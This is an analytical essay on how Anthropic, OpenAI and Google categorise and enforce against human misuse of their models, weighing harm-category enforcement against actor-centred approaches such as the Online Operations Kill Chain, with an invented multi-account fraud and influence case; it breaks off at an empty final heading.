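# How misuse categories at AI companies can miss actors who span them

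## How AI companies sort and police misuse

AI misuse is the use of an AI model to cause harm, by anyone from a lone scammer to an intelligence service. To prevent it, Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini) each publish rules on forbidden uses, run software that looks for breaches, and employ people to decide what happens to the accounts responsible. They organize much of this work by type of harm. A company's list of these types is its misuse taxonomy, which it uses to write rules, build detectors and assign staff. Each type, such as fraud, cyber operations or child sexual abuse material (CSAM), is a harm category.

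A specialist actor is a person or group whose harmful conduct falls into one harm category, while a hybrid actor's falls into two or more. The question is whether companies miss hybrid actors because they sort misuse by harm, and whether they would catch more of them by organising enforcement around actors.

Sorting misuse by type of harm is older than chatbots. *Fighting the Forever War*, a draft textbook by Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn for a Stanford course, describes trust and safety as preventing harm from the technically correct use of a product, and gives each type of abuse its own chapter. It distinguishes this work from information security, which deals with people who break into systems. AI companies need both professions because a model can help a user write a hateful post or an exploit.

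### One account, from rule to referral

A hypothetical user might ask a model to copy a bank's login page and then to write text messages that lure the bank's customers to it. This is phishing, which means stealing passwords by impersonation.

This user first encounters the usage policy, probably without reading it. The user's phishing breaks the rules at both Anthropic and Google, but the two companies classify it differently. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has fifteen headings that begin "Do Not" and puts phishing under fraud. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has four headings and puts phishing under security, with spam and malware.

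Companies then use classifiers, automated detectors that each score text or behaviour for one kind of harm. A threshold is the score, or the standard of evidence, above which a company reviews, bans or reports an account. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company's classifiers are versions of Claude, prompted or specially trained for the job, and that several can run at once on the same conversation, each looking for specific types of harm. They must process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, without using too much computing power or punishing harmless users. To detect known CSAM, the company instead compares digital fingerprints of uploaded images with databases of such material.

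When a classifier flags possible misuse, Anthropic can act before a person reviews the exchange. It can add instructions to the model's prompt that steer the answer or, in a narrow set of cases, block the answer. A phisher may see only a refusal. Anthropic also tells users that a block does not in itself mean they have broken the policy, which is sensible because many security researchers and novelists also ask about harmful subjects.

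Some flags go to a human reviewer. The fullest public account of this stage is OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with violence. Trained staff look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour. They then conclude that the user broke the rules or may commit violence, send the case for closer review, or dismiss it. Google's *Additional usage policies*, which cover developers who build on Gemini, describe what sounds like a narrower task, in which reviewers "confirm or correct the classification" under set guidelines. A reviewer who checks a label has less reason to look elsewhere in the account than one who weighs the whole situation. But Google describes the task in a single sentence, so the two companies' practices may be more alike than their descriptions.

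Reviewers can also read only what the company has kept. Google holds prompts and outputs from the Gemini developer service for 55 days. The rule is usually narrower on its cloud platform, where, according to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, the company may log a customer's prompts once its classifiers detect suspicious activity, and it stores them for up to 90 days. If a hybrid actor's earlier conduct there set off no classifier, a later investigator may find no record of it.

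The company then chooses a penalty. Anthropic may warn a user, throttle or limit the account, suspend it or close it. Google usually tries gentler steps first, starting with an email, and closes accounts as a last resort. OpenAI may extend a ban to the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones, and users it bans can appeal. OpenAI considers the severity of the violation and any earlier violations when choosing a penalty, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026).

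Most cases probably end there. A few go to a threat intelligence team, the investigators who trace deliberate, persistent misusers and link their accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the team's steps: detect the activity, investigate the methods, attribute them to someone where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, improve the safeguards and share the findings. The team gets leads from the enforcement team, outside partners and public sources, as well as from classifiers. Anthropic also asks it to find patterns that existing detectors might miss, partly by watching hacker forums and messaging platforms. So a case can also start with this team. An investigator who learns of the fake bank page from another company can search for the account that made it, and then for other accounts linked to it.

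The last step is referral, which means passing a case to the police or to a body designated by law. The phisher's case may never get this far. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and it applies this test flexibly because a user may not spell out the target, the means and the date. Under its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI reports apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) separately, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse.

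A company can do actor-level review at several points in the sequence. This means judging everything known about a person or group together, across conversations, accounts and harm categories. A reviewer who reads back through an account does some of this, as does an investigator who links one account to another. The companies publish little about how often their staff do this in ordinary cases.

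### Three places where division can occur

A company can divide its work on misuse in its written rules, in its detectors, or in its teams and their reporting lines. Critics tend to focus on the rules because anyone can read them, but the rules may not show how the work is divided. A company with many narrow rules may have one analyst enforce several of them, while another may split the work on a single rule between two departments.

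The same conduct lands in different places in the three companies' rules:

| Conduct | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Computer and network systems; also fraud | Protect people | Security of services |
| Phishing | Fraud | Not named; cyber abuse and scams sit under separate headings | Security of services |
| Scams | Fraud | Empower people | Misinformation and misrepresentation |
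| Terrorism | Violence and hateful behaviour | Protect people | Dangerous or illegal activities |
| CSAM | Children's safety | Keep young people safe | Dangerous or illegal activities |
| Election deception | Democratic processes | Empower people | Misinformation and misrepresentation |

The headings explain the rules to users and are weak evidence of how companies divide the work internally. For example, the last column does not show that one Google employee handles both terrorism and CSAM.

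Still, companies sometimes find their own rules too scattered. Anthropic wrote in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that its rules on fake accounts and fabricated news sites had been "scattered across our elections, fraud, privacy, and disinformation sections". The update, effective 12 November 2026, gathered them under one heading that covers both political and commercial deception. According to Anthropic, the old rules already prohibited all of this conduct, so the scattering left no gap in what the company could punish. But it could have made enforcement harder if staff and detectors had to follow a different set of examples for each of the four sections. The consolidation is also incomplete, since Anthropic still bans fake personas under disinformation as well as under the new heading.

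The companies' threat reports divide misuse in yet another way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, sorts its cases into seven areas of harm: scams and fraud, surveillance, influence operations, cyber operations, conventional weapons, biological misuse, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's outputs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, uses the headings romance scams, scam, virtual targeting and covert IO (influence operations). The scam and influence operation categories roughly match, but "virtual targeting" has no counterpart at Anthropic. The one case under that heading combined requests for information about Americans with emails that resembled social engineering, and another company could have filed it under surveillance, fraud or cyber operations.

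Part of the difference comes from which cases each company chose to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse. OpenAI's February headings include nothing on weapons, although OpenAI forbids weapons development. Even so, the two companies have much the same products and adversaries but don't share a list of categories. A February 2026 report from Google Cloud uses a third list, with five categories of "adversarial misuse". The first is model extraction, which is close to what Anthropic calls distillation. Google's analysts approach misuse from a computer security background. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, as well as on data from Gemini.

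Readers also learn little from these labels about how investigators worked. OpenAI files its scam cases under a type of harm but describes the actor first, then the behaviour, the model's outputs and the impact.

How the detectors divide up misuse is harder to see from outside. Anthropic's classifiers look for specific harms, but the company also uses hierarchical summarisation, in which software summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together for concerns about the whole account. This can reveal conduct that breaks the rules only in aggregate, such as an automated influence operation. Anthropic describes the technique as a way to monitor potentially harmful cyber use and the feature that lets Claude operate a computer, which together make up only part of its traffic. OpenAI also warns that a message may look harmless until it is read alongside others, and it has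 trained ChatGPT to pick up such signs across long conversations. Neither company explains in these accounts where its thresholds lie. Nor does either say whether a near miss on one classifier makes another more sensitive, though for hybrid actors this may matter more than anything in the usage policies.

The third place is the teams, for which the best public evidence is job advertisements. In July, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent dangerous misuse, including analysts focused on chemicals and explosives, nuclear weapons, financial scams and cybercrime. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Child Safety* (2026) is a separate post. The analyst in Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026) starts with flagged activity on cyberattacks, malware and exploitation, escalates cases that are new, ambiguous or severe, and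 reports gaps in the policy to the people who write it. The role may later widen to other areas.

Other jobs do not follow the divisions in the written rules. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Integrity & Authenticity* (2026) assigns one person influence operations, election interference and the surveillance of individuals, which the usage policy lists under separate headings. Fraud has one main heading in the policy, but the work is split between two teams. Anthropic's fraud policy analyst is on the Integrity & Authenticity team, while the analyst in its *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Fraud & Scams* (2026) is on the account abuse team. At least one role is not tied to a single type of harm. hotfix.jobs listed an Anthropic opening for an analyst of ban evasion and recidivism, who links accounts across identities to catch people returning after a ban.

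OpenAI has a similar mixture. Its child safety team handles detection, review and enforcement for its own set of policies, according to the job listing *Child Safety Enforcement Specialist*. The team is part of the Intelligence & Investigations department, which *Technical Abuse Investigator* describes as pursuing misuse generally and critical or novel harms in particular. A listing for an investigator in that department, as copied by The Rundown AI, asks for deep expertise in at least one domain, such as extremism or fraud. But OpenAI also expects a child safety investigator to help with cases in other high-risk areas when they involve children. The job in *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* is in the Security department, whose threat intelligence team also pursues people who misuse the models. OpenAI seems to have kept the old split between information security and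 trust and safety, and both departments could plausibly investigate a hacker who also runs scams.

Job advertisements show whom a company wants to hire and for which team, but not whether its cyber and fraud analysts share case files. Showing that dividing misuse by category lets hybrid actors through would require evidence about the detectors and the teams, and most public information is about the rules.

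### A different list: capability categories

Frontier safety frameworks, the companies' plans for severe risks from their most advanced models, also have categories, which are easy to confuse with harm categories. These capability categories concern what a model could enable someone to do, while harm categories concern what a user has done or tried to do. In 2025, as TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reported, Anthropic put its Claude Opus 4 model under a higher tier of safeguards because the model might have reached a certain level of risk. The safeguards included real-time classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic based the decision on the model's abilities and did not need a user to have misused it first. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 stayed on the lower tier.

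Anthropic checks whether a new model follows its usage policy on subjects such as child exploitation. For cyber harm and weapons of mass destruction, it also runs separate tests of uplift, the extra ability a person gains from the model.

Enforcement does connect the two lists. A finding about a model's capabilities can lead to heavier detection for one kind of harm, so an actor who pursues both nerve agents and romance scams may be watched far more closely for the first. It can also lead to more logging across every kind of harm. For models it designates "Advanced AI", including Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days, whether or not a classifier flags them. OpenAI has even hired for a capability risk as if it were a harm category, with the role *Abuse Investigator (AI Self-Improvement Risk)*.

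### Blind spots

A blind spot is harmful conduct that a company misses, or acts on only in part, because of how it draws or staffs its categories. If a fraud classifier fails to detect a specialist fraudster, that is an ordinary error, not a blind spot. To call something a blind spot, one has to show that the company would probably have caught it with the same evidence and equally good detectors if it had drawn the categories differently or looked at them together.

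Blind spots come in three forms. In one, the conduct fits no category. For example, a restaurant owner might use a model to script thousands of fake bookings to ruin a rival, and there might be no detector or review queue for that kind of sabotage. Catch-all rules, such as Anthropic's ban on violating applicable law, can prohibit such conduct, but a company still needs a classifier to detect it or an analyst to review it. This kind of blind spot can hurt the victims of specialists as easily as those of hybrid actors.

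In another form, the conduct stays below the threshold in every category. Suppose an account asks about a politician's daily route, what a staff pass looks like and the weak points of a crowd barrier. The surveillance, fraud and violence classifiers each return a score slightly too low for review, but anyone who read the three requests together might be alarmed. Detecting this form depends more than the others on whether detectors share their results.

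The last form occurs when a company acts on conduct in one category and doesn't examine the rest. For example, a fraud analyst might ban a romance scammer and close the file without opening the conversations in which the same person planned to blackmail a fourteen-year-old. This form is the hardest of the three to notice because the company's records correctly show a successful fraud ban. But nobody has made the referral that might have protected the child, and the scammer can open an account with another company the same afternoon.

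## The case for organising enforcement around actors

People who want to organise enforcement around actors think an analyst should start with the actor, find out everything that person is doing, and only then decide which rules the conduct breaks. They think fraud teams ask for the wrong thing, because a fraud analyst can ban a romance scammer without reading the rest of the account and still have done the job.

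Nimmo and Hutchins (2023) set out the most developed version of this view in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*. Both worked at Meta at the time, Nimmo as its global threat intelligence lead and Hutchins as an investigator of influence operations. Hutchins had earlier helped invent the Intrusion Kill Chain at the defence company Lockheed Martin. A kill chain breaks an attack into steps so that defenders can interrupt it, preferably early. By 2023 there were separate kill chains for hacking, influence operations, account takeovers and fraud, but Nimmo and Hutchins pointed out that many operations span more than one type. They argued that analysing a mixed operation through a framework built for one threat risks missing important parts of it, enforcing too little and reinforcing the separation between teams.

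Supporters' best example is the Russian military intelligence operation against Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign in 2016. The operators wrote malware, registered imitation Google domains and stole emails. They also published the emails through a website called DCLeaks and invented a writer, "Alice Donovan", who submitted articles to news outlets. A specialist in hacking could have fully understood the break-in without coming across Donovan.

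Nimmo and Hutchins also cite two unrelated operations that combined hacking with disinformation, Ghostwriter and one from Azerbaijan. These cases show that hybrid actors exist and that some work for governments. They are weaker evidence of blind spots, since Meta caught the Azerbaijani operation, and Nimmo and Hutchins do not identify one that escaped because separate teams each looked at part of it.

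### The Online Operations Kill Chain

In an interview for The Record's *As major elections loom, Meta unveils its internal Online Operations Kill Chain*, Nimmo described how the model began. After joining Meta, he compared notes with investigators of espionage, fraud and terrorism, and they kept having the same reaction: "Hang on, your bad guys do that too?" Operators' methods overlap because anyone who runs an operation online, whether a spy or a seller of fake sunglasses, usually needs an internet address, an email address or phone number, and some accounts. Most then need to disguise those accounts.

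The Online Operations Kill Chain has ten phases and starts earlier than most kill chains, which begin with reconnaissance. Nimmo and Hutchins reason that a spy who studies targets on social media probably already has an account and a false identity.

Operators first acquire assets, meaning anything they control, from malware to bank accounts to an office. They disguise these assets, gather information, and coordinate and plan. They may test a platform's defences, for example by posting variations of a banned image to see which get through. To evade detection, they repeatedly use tricks such as writing "vaxcin" to get past a filter for the French word for vaccine.

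Nimmo and Hutchins divide attempts to reach people into two phases. Indiscriminate engagement means posting material and hoping people see it. One Russian operation, for example, put a blog about European politics on a forum about Pakistan's civil service. Targeted engagement means putting material in front of chosen people through adverts, hashtags or personal emails. Another phase, compromising assets, means breaking into or taking over other people's accounts and information. The last phase, enabling longevity, includes attempts to survive a ban. After Twitter removed one persona belonging to the Chinese network Spamouflage, its operators returned with the same name and picture and the message "This is my new account."

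Operators can skip phases. Each phase has three levels of detail, and the phase itself is the broadest, a tactic such as acquiring assets. A technique is a way of carrying out that tactic, such as acquiring an email address. A procedure is a specific version of the technique, such as getting an encrypted address from a particular provider.

Much of the argument depends on the difference between tactics and procedures. Sexual predators pose as adolescents, scammers pose as army officers, and one group of Iranian spies posed as recruiters, journalists and an aerobics instructor. They all use the same tactic, but that is almost no evidence that they are connected. A shared procedure is more useful to an investigator. Nimmo and Hutchins imagine an influence operation that uses a niche email provider and profile pictures from a particular image generator. If investigators find the same kind of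 picture in espionage, harassment and spam, they can build one detector that helps against all of them. They can also look for the combination of picture and email provider, which might expose this operation's new accounts before they post anything.

The difficulty is that honest people also use encrypted email, private networks and invented profile pictures. The early steps that fraudsters and spies have in common are often steps that ordinary users take too. Looking for combinations of these signs helps, but how much depends on how rare the combination is among ordinary users.

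The kill chain also gives investigators a different stopping point. Hutchins told The Record that older guidance for responding to attacks listed the defender's tasks, such as detecting and containing a threat, but not how to tell when those tasks were complete. Under the kill chain, investigators are finished when they can recreate what the adversary did. By that standard, the analyst who banned the romance scammer had barely started. This is the strongest argument for organising enforcement around actors, because it gives the analyst a reason to keep reading after the ban.

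Organising enforcement around actors can also bring in conduct that no category covers. Members of V_V, an anti-vaccine harassment movement that Meta took down in 2021, booked large numbers of vaccination appointments and cancelled them at the last minute. Nimmo and Hutchins record these bookings with the rest of V_V's activity, under "compromising assets".

### An invented operation, phase by phase

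Suppose a group wants to defeat a candidate for mayor and make some money. It sets up a fake charity for injured dockworkers and opens three accounts with an AI company. It uses one to write appeals for donations, another to write phishing emails to the candidate's staff, and the third to write articles attacking the candidate. The company has separate fraud, cyber and influence teams.

| Phase | What the group does | What the teams could see |
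|---|---|---|
| Acquiring assets | Registers a website, buys phone numbers, opens the three accounts | All: consecutive phone numbers and the same payment card |
| Disguising assets | Invents Marta Lind, the charity's coordinator | All: each account writes in Lind's name |
| Gathering information | Researches local donors, campaign staff and complaints about the port | Fraud: donors. Cyber: staff. Influence: complaints |
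| Coordinating and planning | Asks the model for one calendar of appeals, emails and articles | Only the team that reviews the account used for the request |
| Testing defences | Sends trial phishing emails to itself and asks why they went to spam | Cyber |
| Evading detection | Rewords appeals and emails to get past spam filters | Fraud: appeals. Cyber: emails |
| Indiscriminate engagement | Puts articles on its own sham news site | Influence: drafts |
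| Targeted engagement | Writes to donors, staff and reporters | Each team: drafts of one kind |
| Compromising assets | Steals a password, copies staff emails and has the model summarise them | Cyber: the emails. Influence: quotations from them in articles |
| Enabling longevity | Opens a new account as Lind after a ban | Fraud, if it made the ban |

Each team has a weak case by itself. The appeals read like any charity's, the emails to staff look like invitations to a meeting, and the articles are ordinary criticism of a politician. The fraud analyst might discover that the charity does not exist and ban the account that wrote the appeals, but the other two accounts would stay active.

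If the analysts compare files, they can connect the accounts through the payment card, the phone numbers and Lind's name. The comparison also strengthens the evidence for each harm. The phishing makes an innocent explanation for the charity much less likely, and the stolen emails explain how the articles can quote the candidate's staff. The company could then ban all three accounts. If it had noticed the matching sign-up details, it might have banned them before any donor lost money.

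However, this group's carelessness makes the analysts' work easier. A group that used separate cards, phone numbers and names would leave them much less to compare, and they might never learn that they were investigating the same people.

### What the model leaves out

AI companies may also see less of the chain than Meta does. Nimmo later moved to OpenAI, where he and Flossman wrote the October 2024 threat report. CyberScoop quoted its finding that threat actors mostly used the company's models in "a specific, intermediate phase of activity", after they had acquired email addresses and social media accounts but before they had released their posts or malware. An AI company therefore has a limited view of the early steps that different operations share. It mostly sees the drafting, where a scam message and a political article look least alike. But it still has its own sign-up records, and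 it may see a user invent a persona.

The company may not even see all the drafting. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in their work. If the group had written its articles with a competitor's model, cooperation between OpenAI's own teams would not have revealed them.

OpenAI already accepts part of the argument for organising enforcement around actors. According to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), its cyber investigations concentrate on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". This describes how its investigators work on the cases they take up, and the company may handle an ordinary flag quite differently.

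Nimmo and Hutchins limit their model to what investigators can observe or demonstrate with high confidence, which excludes an operation's strategic goal. They also built it for operations aimed at people. Hutchins contrasted these with break-ins through network equipment, which are meant to go unseen. Several serious kinds of AI misuse therefore fit the model badly. A user who wants help growing a pathogen has no audience to engage, and neither does a company that trains a rival model on Claude's outputs.

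Analysts also cannot use the kill chain to determine which rule someone broke. Nimmo and Hutchins give a broad working definition of harm and leave aside the debate over how to define harmful behaviour. An analyst could fill in all ten phases for Lind's group and still need a fraud rule to justify a ban. An analyst who finds CSAM in an account also has to recognise it as CSAM to report it to the right body. Nimmo and Hutchins do not propose to abolish specialists, but want teams that work on scams, harassment and elections to record their findings in the same terms and compare them.

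Even a common vocabulary has been slow to develop. Nimmo told The Record that one investigator may use "persistence" to mean posting repeatedly, while another uses it for malware that stays on a computer. Two years later, *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (2025) listed the Online Operations Kill Chain beside several competing frameworks and described it as a tool for analysing influence campaigns, the kind of narrow use its inventors wanted to avoid.

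### Actors, behaviour and content

An older framework helps explain why one team can miss what another would notice. *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) separates three aspects of disinformation: who is behind a campaign, how they spread it, and what it says. François, then at the network analysis company Graphika, observed that platforms split disinformation into different violations handled by separate teams, while the people behind it used many products and platforms at once.

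In September 2014, for example, Twitter accounts spread reports of a chemical disaster in Louisiana. Officials soon worked out that it was a hoax. It later emerged that the accounts had coordinated to imitate a local panic, but platforms and the US government took years to confirm that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, ran them. Waiting to identify the actor before responding would have taken far too long, but only removing the false posts would have left the troll farm free to try again.

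In March 2019, Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines. It said it acted because the operators had coordinated and used fake accounts, not because of what they posted. Later analysis found hate speech and doctored photographs of politicians among the posts. Because Facebook acted on the operators' behaviour, it could remove the whole network without first deciding which content rule applied.

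François also comes closer than Nimmo and Hutchins to describing a real blind spot. Before the 2016 election, cybersecurity professionals concentrated on protecting networks and paid too little attention to what the same kinds of actors were doing on social media. In 2017 Facebook acknowledged that its security team had needed to look beyond hacking, malware, spam and scams to attempts to manipulate civic discourse. The cause is still uncertain. The division of work may have kept the security team from looking for such attempts, or hardly anyone may have recognised covert influence as a problem for platforms yet.

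François sees a place for judging content as well as actors. She writes that "each dimension matters" and that each needs different expertise. She also warns that outsiders can see posts far more easily than they can check a company's claims about who wrote them or whether the accounts coordinated. A user banned for belonging to a network has a harder time contesting the decision than one banned for a post, particularly if the company keeps its evidence secret. Pamment's *Crafting an EU Disinformation Framework* later added degree and effect to François's three dimensions.

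### What classifications leave unseen

There is also a more general argument, from research on classification. *Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999) examines how people make and use classifications of diseases, race and nursing work. It describes an ideal classification as one that applies the same principles throughout, puts no item in two categories and has a place for every item. Bowker and Star had never found a working system that met these requirements and doubted that one could.

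Misuse taxonomies seem to fall short in the same ways. Anthropic's, for example, has two headings for malware and a catch-all ban on breaking the law. Overlap need not cause problems, since a company can give an account several labels, but it does when the company also uses the label to decide who reviews the account.

Bowker and Star show how a category can disappear along with the things in it. British records for 1650 list 31 deaths from wolves. By 1948 the international list of causes of death had separate entries for dogs and rats, but a death by wolf could appear only as part of a broader group. When doctors stopped diagnosing hysteria, they spread the patients across many other diagnoses, and those patients no longer had a reason to see the same doctors or learn from one another. If a company records Lind's group as one fraud case, one phishing case and one influence case, its statistics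 likewise include all three cases but don't show that one group was behind them.

This supports the case for actors only up to a point. Bowker and Star believe that every category inevitably favours one point of view and silences another, and "actor" is a category too. A company that sorts its cases into state groups and criminal gangs may overlook the lone user who is neither, or fail to notice that unrelated people have found the same weakness in its model. Bowker and Star recommend classifications that people can revise and that preserve a record of how they were made. A company could follow this advice whether it organises enforcement around actors or types of misuse.

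People who work on online safety increasingly say that different kinds of harm are merging. The European Commission's *Hybridisation of Online Threats* (2026) summarises a report as finding that terrorist material, CSAM, intimate image abuse and disinformation "hybridise and amplify one another". That report, Tech Against Terrorism's *Post Event Report* (2025), summarises three workshops held in Lille in April 2025, each with 40 participants. Participants wanted regulators to harmonise their definitions across CSAM, terrorism and disinformation, and speakers proposed a common online platform for sharing information to break down the separation between fields.

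The report is good evidence of what these practitioners, who included people from regulators, police and large platforms, worry about, but poor evidence of how often the harms combine, because it counts no actors or cases. The only case study it describes concerns algorithms that lead people towards racist conspiracy theories, which is a different problem from one person committing several harms. One table of participants even suggested that Europe agree on common moderation rules by starting with the least disputed subjects, such as CSAM, which would mean proceeding one harm category at a time.

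Others have raised the same concern in child protection. In May 2025, GIFCT, an industry body that works against terrorism online, held a webinar with the Tech Coalition on "hybridized threat networks" that combine extremism with harm to children (GIFCT, 2025). The Trust & Safety Forum's announcement of a later panel, *Hybrid Harms, Siloed Solutions*, describes loosely connected "Com" networks, including 764, where CSAM, extremism, self-harm and gore overlap. It lists "highly specialised single domain teams" among the approaches these networks challenge.

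### The critique of kill chains

Kill chains can create blind spots of their own. *Cybersecurity in practice* (Muller, 2024) examines the Lockheed Martin model and its successors, using interviews and observation inside cybersecurity organisations in Norway, the United States and Britain. Muller argues that the model, which has its roots in American military targeting, gives analysts predetermined categories of threat and directs them to the step they expect next. For instance, analysts who find an attacker installing malware look for the remote connection that usually follows, and may neglect other routes through the network.

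The criticism only partly applies to the Online Operations Kill Chain. Nimmo and Hutchins allow for missing phases, and Hutchins says that an investigator can start at any phase and work in both directions. Nimmo uses the phases as a checklist of what an investigation may have missed. But a checklist based on operations that Meta has caught will still work best for finding similar ones, and an investigator may take a blank entry to mean that nothing happened in that phase.

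Muller also objects that the method needs a constant supply of new data and so perpetuates the need for surveillance. This objection is harder to answer. To connect Lind's accounts on the day they opened, the AI company would have had to compare phone numbers and payment cards across users whom no classifier had flagged, including the staff of real charities.

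## The case for keeping harm categories separate

One reason to keep harm categories separate is to protect the privacy of innocent users, such as the charity workers caught up in a search for Lind's group. A company that combines every weak signal about a person builds a profile of them, and divisions between teams limit how much any one reviewer can infer. The other reason is that categories such as CSAM and fraud involve such different laws, evidence and expertise that a team responsible for both might handle both badly.

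### What the law requires for CSAM

In the United States, an AI company that finds CSAM must report it, but no general law requires the company to report a romance scammer. Section 2258A of the U.S. Code's Title 18, *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires online providers to report apparent child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible after they gain actual knowledge of it. They may also report an offence of this kind that seems planned or imminent. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Title 18, §2258A*, a provider with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that.

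The law also restricts what staff can do with the material. An analyst can save a phishing email and show it to colleagues, but possessing CSAM is a crime. Providers get limited legal protection for handling it to report it, but they must store it securely and, under a companion provision, section 2258B, minimise the number of employees who can see it. That comes close to requiring a separate team. Testing a classifier is also harder, because a child safety team generally can't lawfully generate fake CSAM the way a fraud team can write fake phishing emails.

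These rules restrict access to images, though, so a child safety analyst can still warn the fraud team about an account without showing anyone an image. Separation can even weaken the reporting duty, which depends on what the company knows. If the fraud analyst never opens the romance scammer's conversations about the fourteen-year-old, the company may never learn the facts that would oblige it to report, and the child would be left unprotected even though the company had complied with the law.

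### What providers find useful against each kind of abuse

The practical argument also depends on whether different harms need different detection methods. To study this question for *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, Pfefferkorn (2022) sent a survey to 58 people at online service providers between April and June 2021 and analysed answers from 13, who represented 11 companies and organisations. Their services ranged from Lobste.rs, a link-sharing site with about 2,000 monthly users, to WhatsApp, with about two billion.

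For each of 12 kinds of abuse, respondents chose the method their organisation found most useful for detection. The options were user reports, metadata and automated content scanning. Metadata is information about a message or account, such as an internet address, rather than what the message says. The table counts the respondents who chose each option, excluding those who declined to answer or said the question did not apply.

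| Kind of abuse | Scanning content | Metadata | User reports | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM | 7 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Grooming and other child sexual exploitation | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Phishing or malware | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Spam | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Bots or inauthentic behaviour | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Terrorism | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Adult pornography | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Self-harm | 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
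| Harassment | 1 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Hate speech | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Copyright and similar infringement | 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| False or misleading information | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Pfefferkorn's respondents clearly preferred content scanning only for CSAM. For harassment the result was almost the reverse, with seven choosing user reports and one choosing scanning. Pfefferkorn did not ask for reasons, but fingerprint matching makes known CSAM unusually easy to find. It works less well for terrorist content, because a news report may show the same footage as a propaganda video. A company that built its whole system around what works for CSAM would probably do poorly against most other harms.

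The answers also suggest that some harm categories are too broad. Companies usually put CSAM and grooming together under child safety, but respondents who strongly preferred scanning for CSAM were evenly split between scanning and user reports for grooming.

The survey received only thirteen answers, most of them from organisations where Pfefferkorn or a supervisor had contacts. It did not define "most useful", so one respondent may have been thinking of accuracy and another of the number of cases found. Pfefferkorn also points out that some large platforms have credited automated tools with catching most abuse of certain kinds, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

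A bigger problem here is that chatbots differ from the services in the survey. Someone who receives a threat on WhatsApp can report it to WhatsApp, but the recipient of a phishing email usually doesn't know that a model wrote it, and only the user and the model took part in the conversation that produced it. AI companies therefore mostly do without user reports, the method that ranked first or joint first for 11 of the 12 kinds of abuse, and have to rely more on scanning and metadata.

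The survey's metadata findings support organising enforcement around actors. Nine respondents said their organisations used metadata to fight abuse. All nine used internet addresses, account names and the frequency of account activity, and eight used earlier reports about the account. All nine applied metadata to spam and bots, eight to CSAM, eight to phishing or malware, and five to terrorism. A suspicious internet address can matter in any of these cases. The survey therefore supports separate classifiers for content, but not separate records about accounts.

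### Expertise, mistakes and appeals

An analyst who works on nerve agents has to distinguish a chemistry student's question from a step in a synthesis. A child safety analyst has to know the coded words abusers use, and a fraud analyst has to know how criminals move stolen money. Hardly anyone can do all of this well, which is presumably why Anthropic advertises separate jobs for analysts of explosives and financial scams. A generalist who reads a whole account might see the message that reveals the misuse and not recognise it.

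This is a good argument against replacing specialists with generalists, but a weaker one against showing specialists more of the account. A fraud analyst with no training in chemistry can still notice that a scammer has asked about nerve agents and call a colleague. Coded language is harder, because an analyst who doesn't know the code won't realise there is anything to pass on. The company would have to train its fraud analysts to recognise the most common signs of other harms, or run the other classifiers on the account as well.

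The consequences of mistakes also differ between harm categories. If a company wrongly bans someone for fraud, that person loses an account and may get it back on appeal. A wrong accusation about CSAM can start a police investigation. In 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* that Google had closed a San Francisco father's account over photographs he had taken for a doctor of his young son's swollen groin. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google did not restore the account. With biological weapons, a company may accept blocking many harmless questions because one missed case could kill a great many people.

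Separate thresholds let a company make these tradeoffs one harm at a time. If it merged everything into a single score for how dangerous a user seems, it would have to decide how much suspected fraud equals a little suspected terrorism, and I doubt anyone could defend the answer. A company can set each threshold separately and still let reviewers see all the scores.

Appeals are also easier when the accusation is specific. A user banned for phishing can explain that the emails were part of a security exercise at work, but a user banned for "a concerning pattern of activity" has nothing definite to answer. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) generally requires a hosting service that suspends an account for breaking its terms to tell the user which term it relied on and why the conduct broke it. A company therefore needs categories by the time it announces a decision, though not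 necessarily when it starts to investigate.

Managers also have reason to like categories, because they make performance easier to measure. Managers can test a fraud classifier on a thousand expert-labelled conversations and see what share of the fraud it catches. They have no comparable test for actor-level review, because nobody has a list of all the hybrid actors the company should have found. However, an easy measure can also mislead, as the fraud team's figures would if the team counted the ban on the romance scammer as a success.

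### Duties that cut across categories

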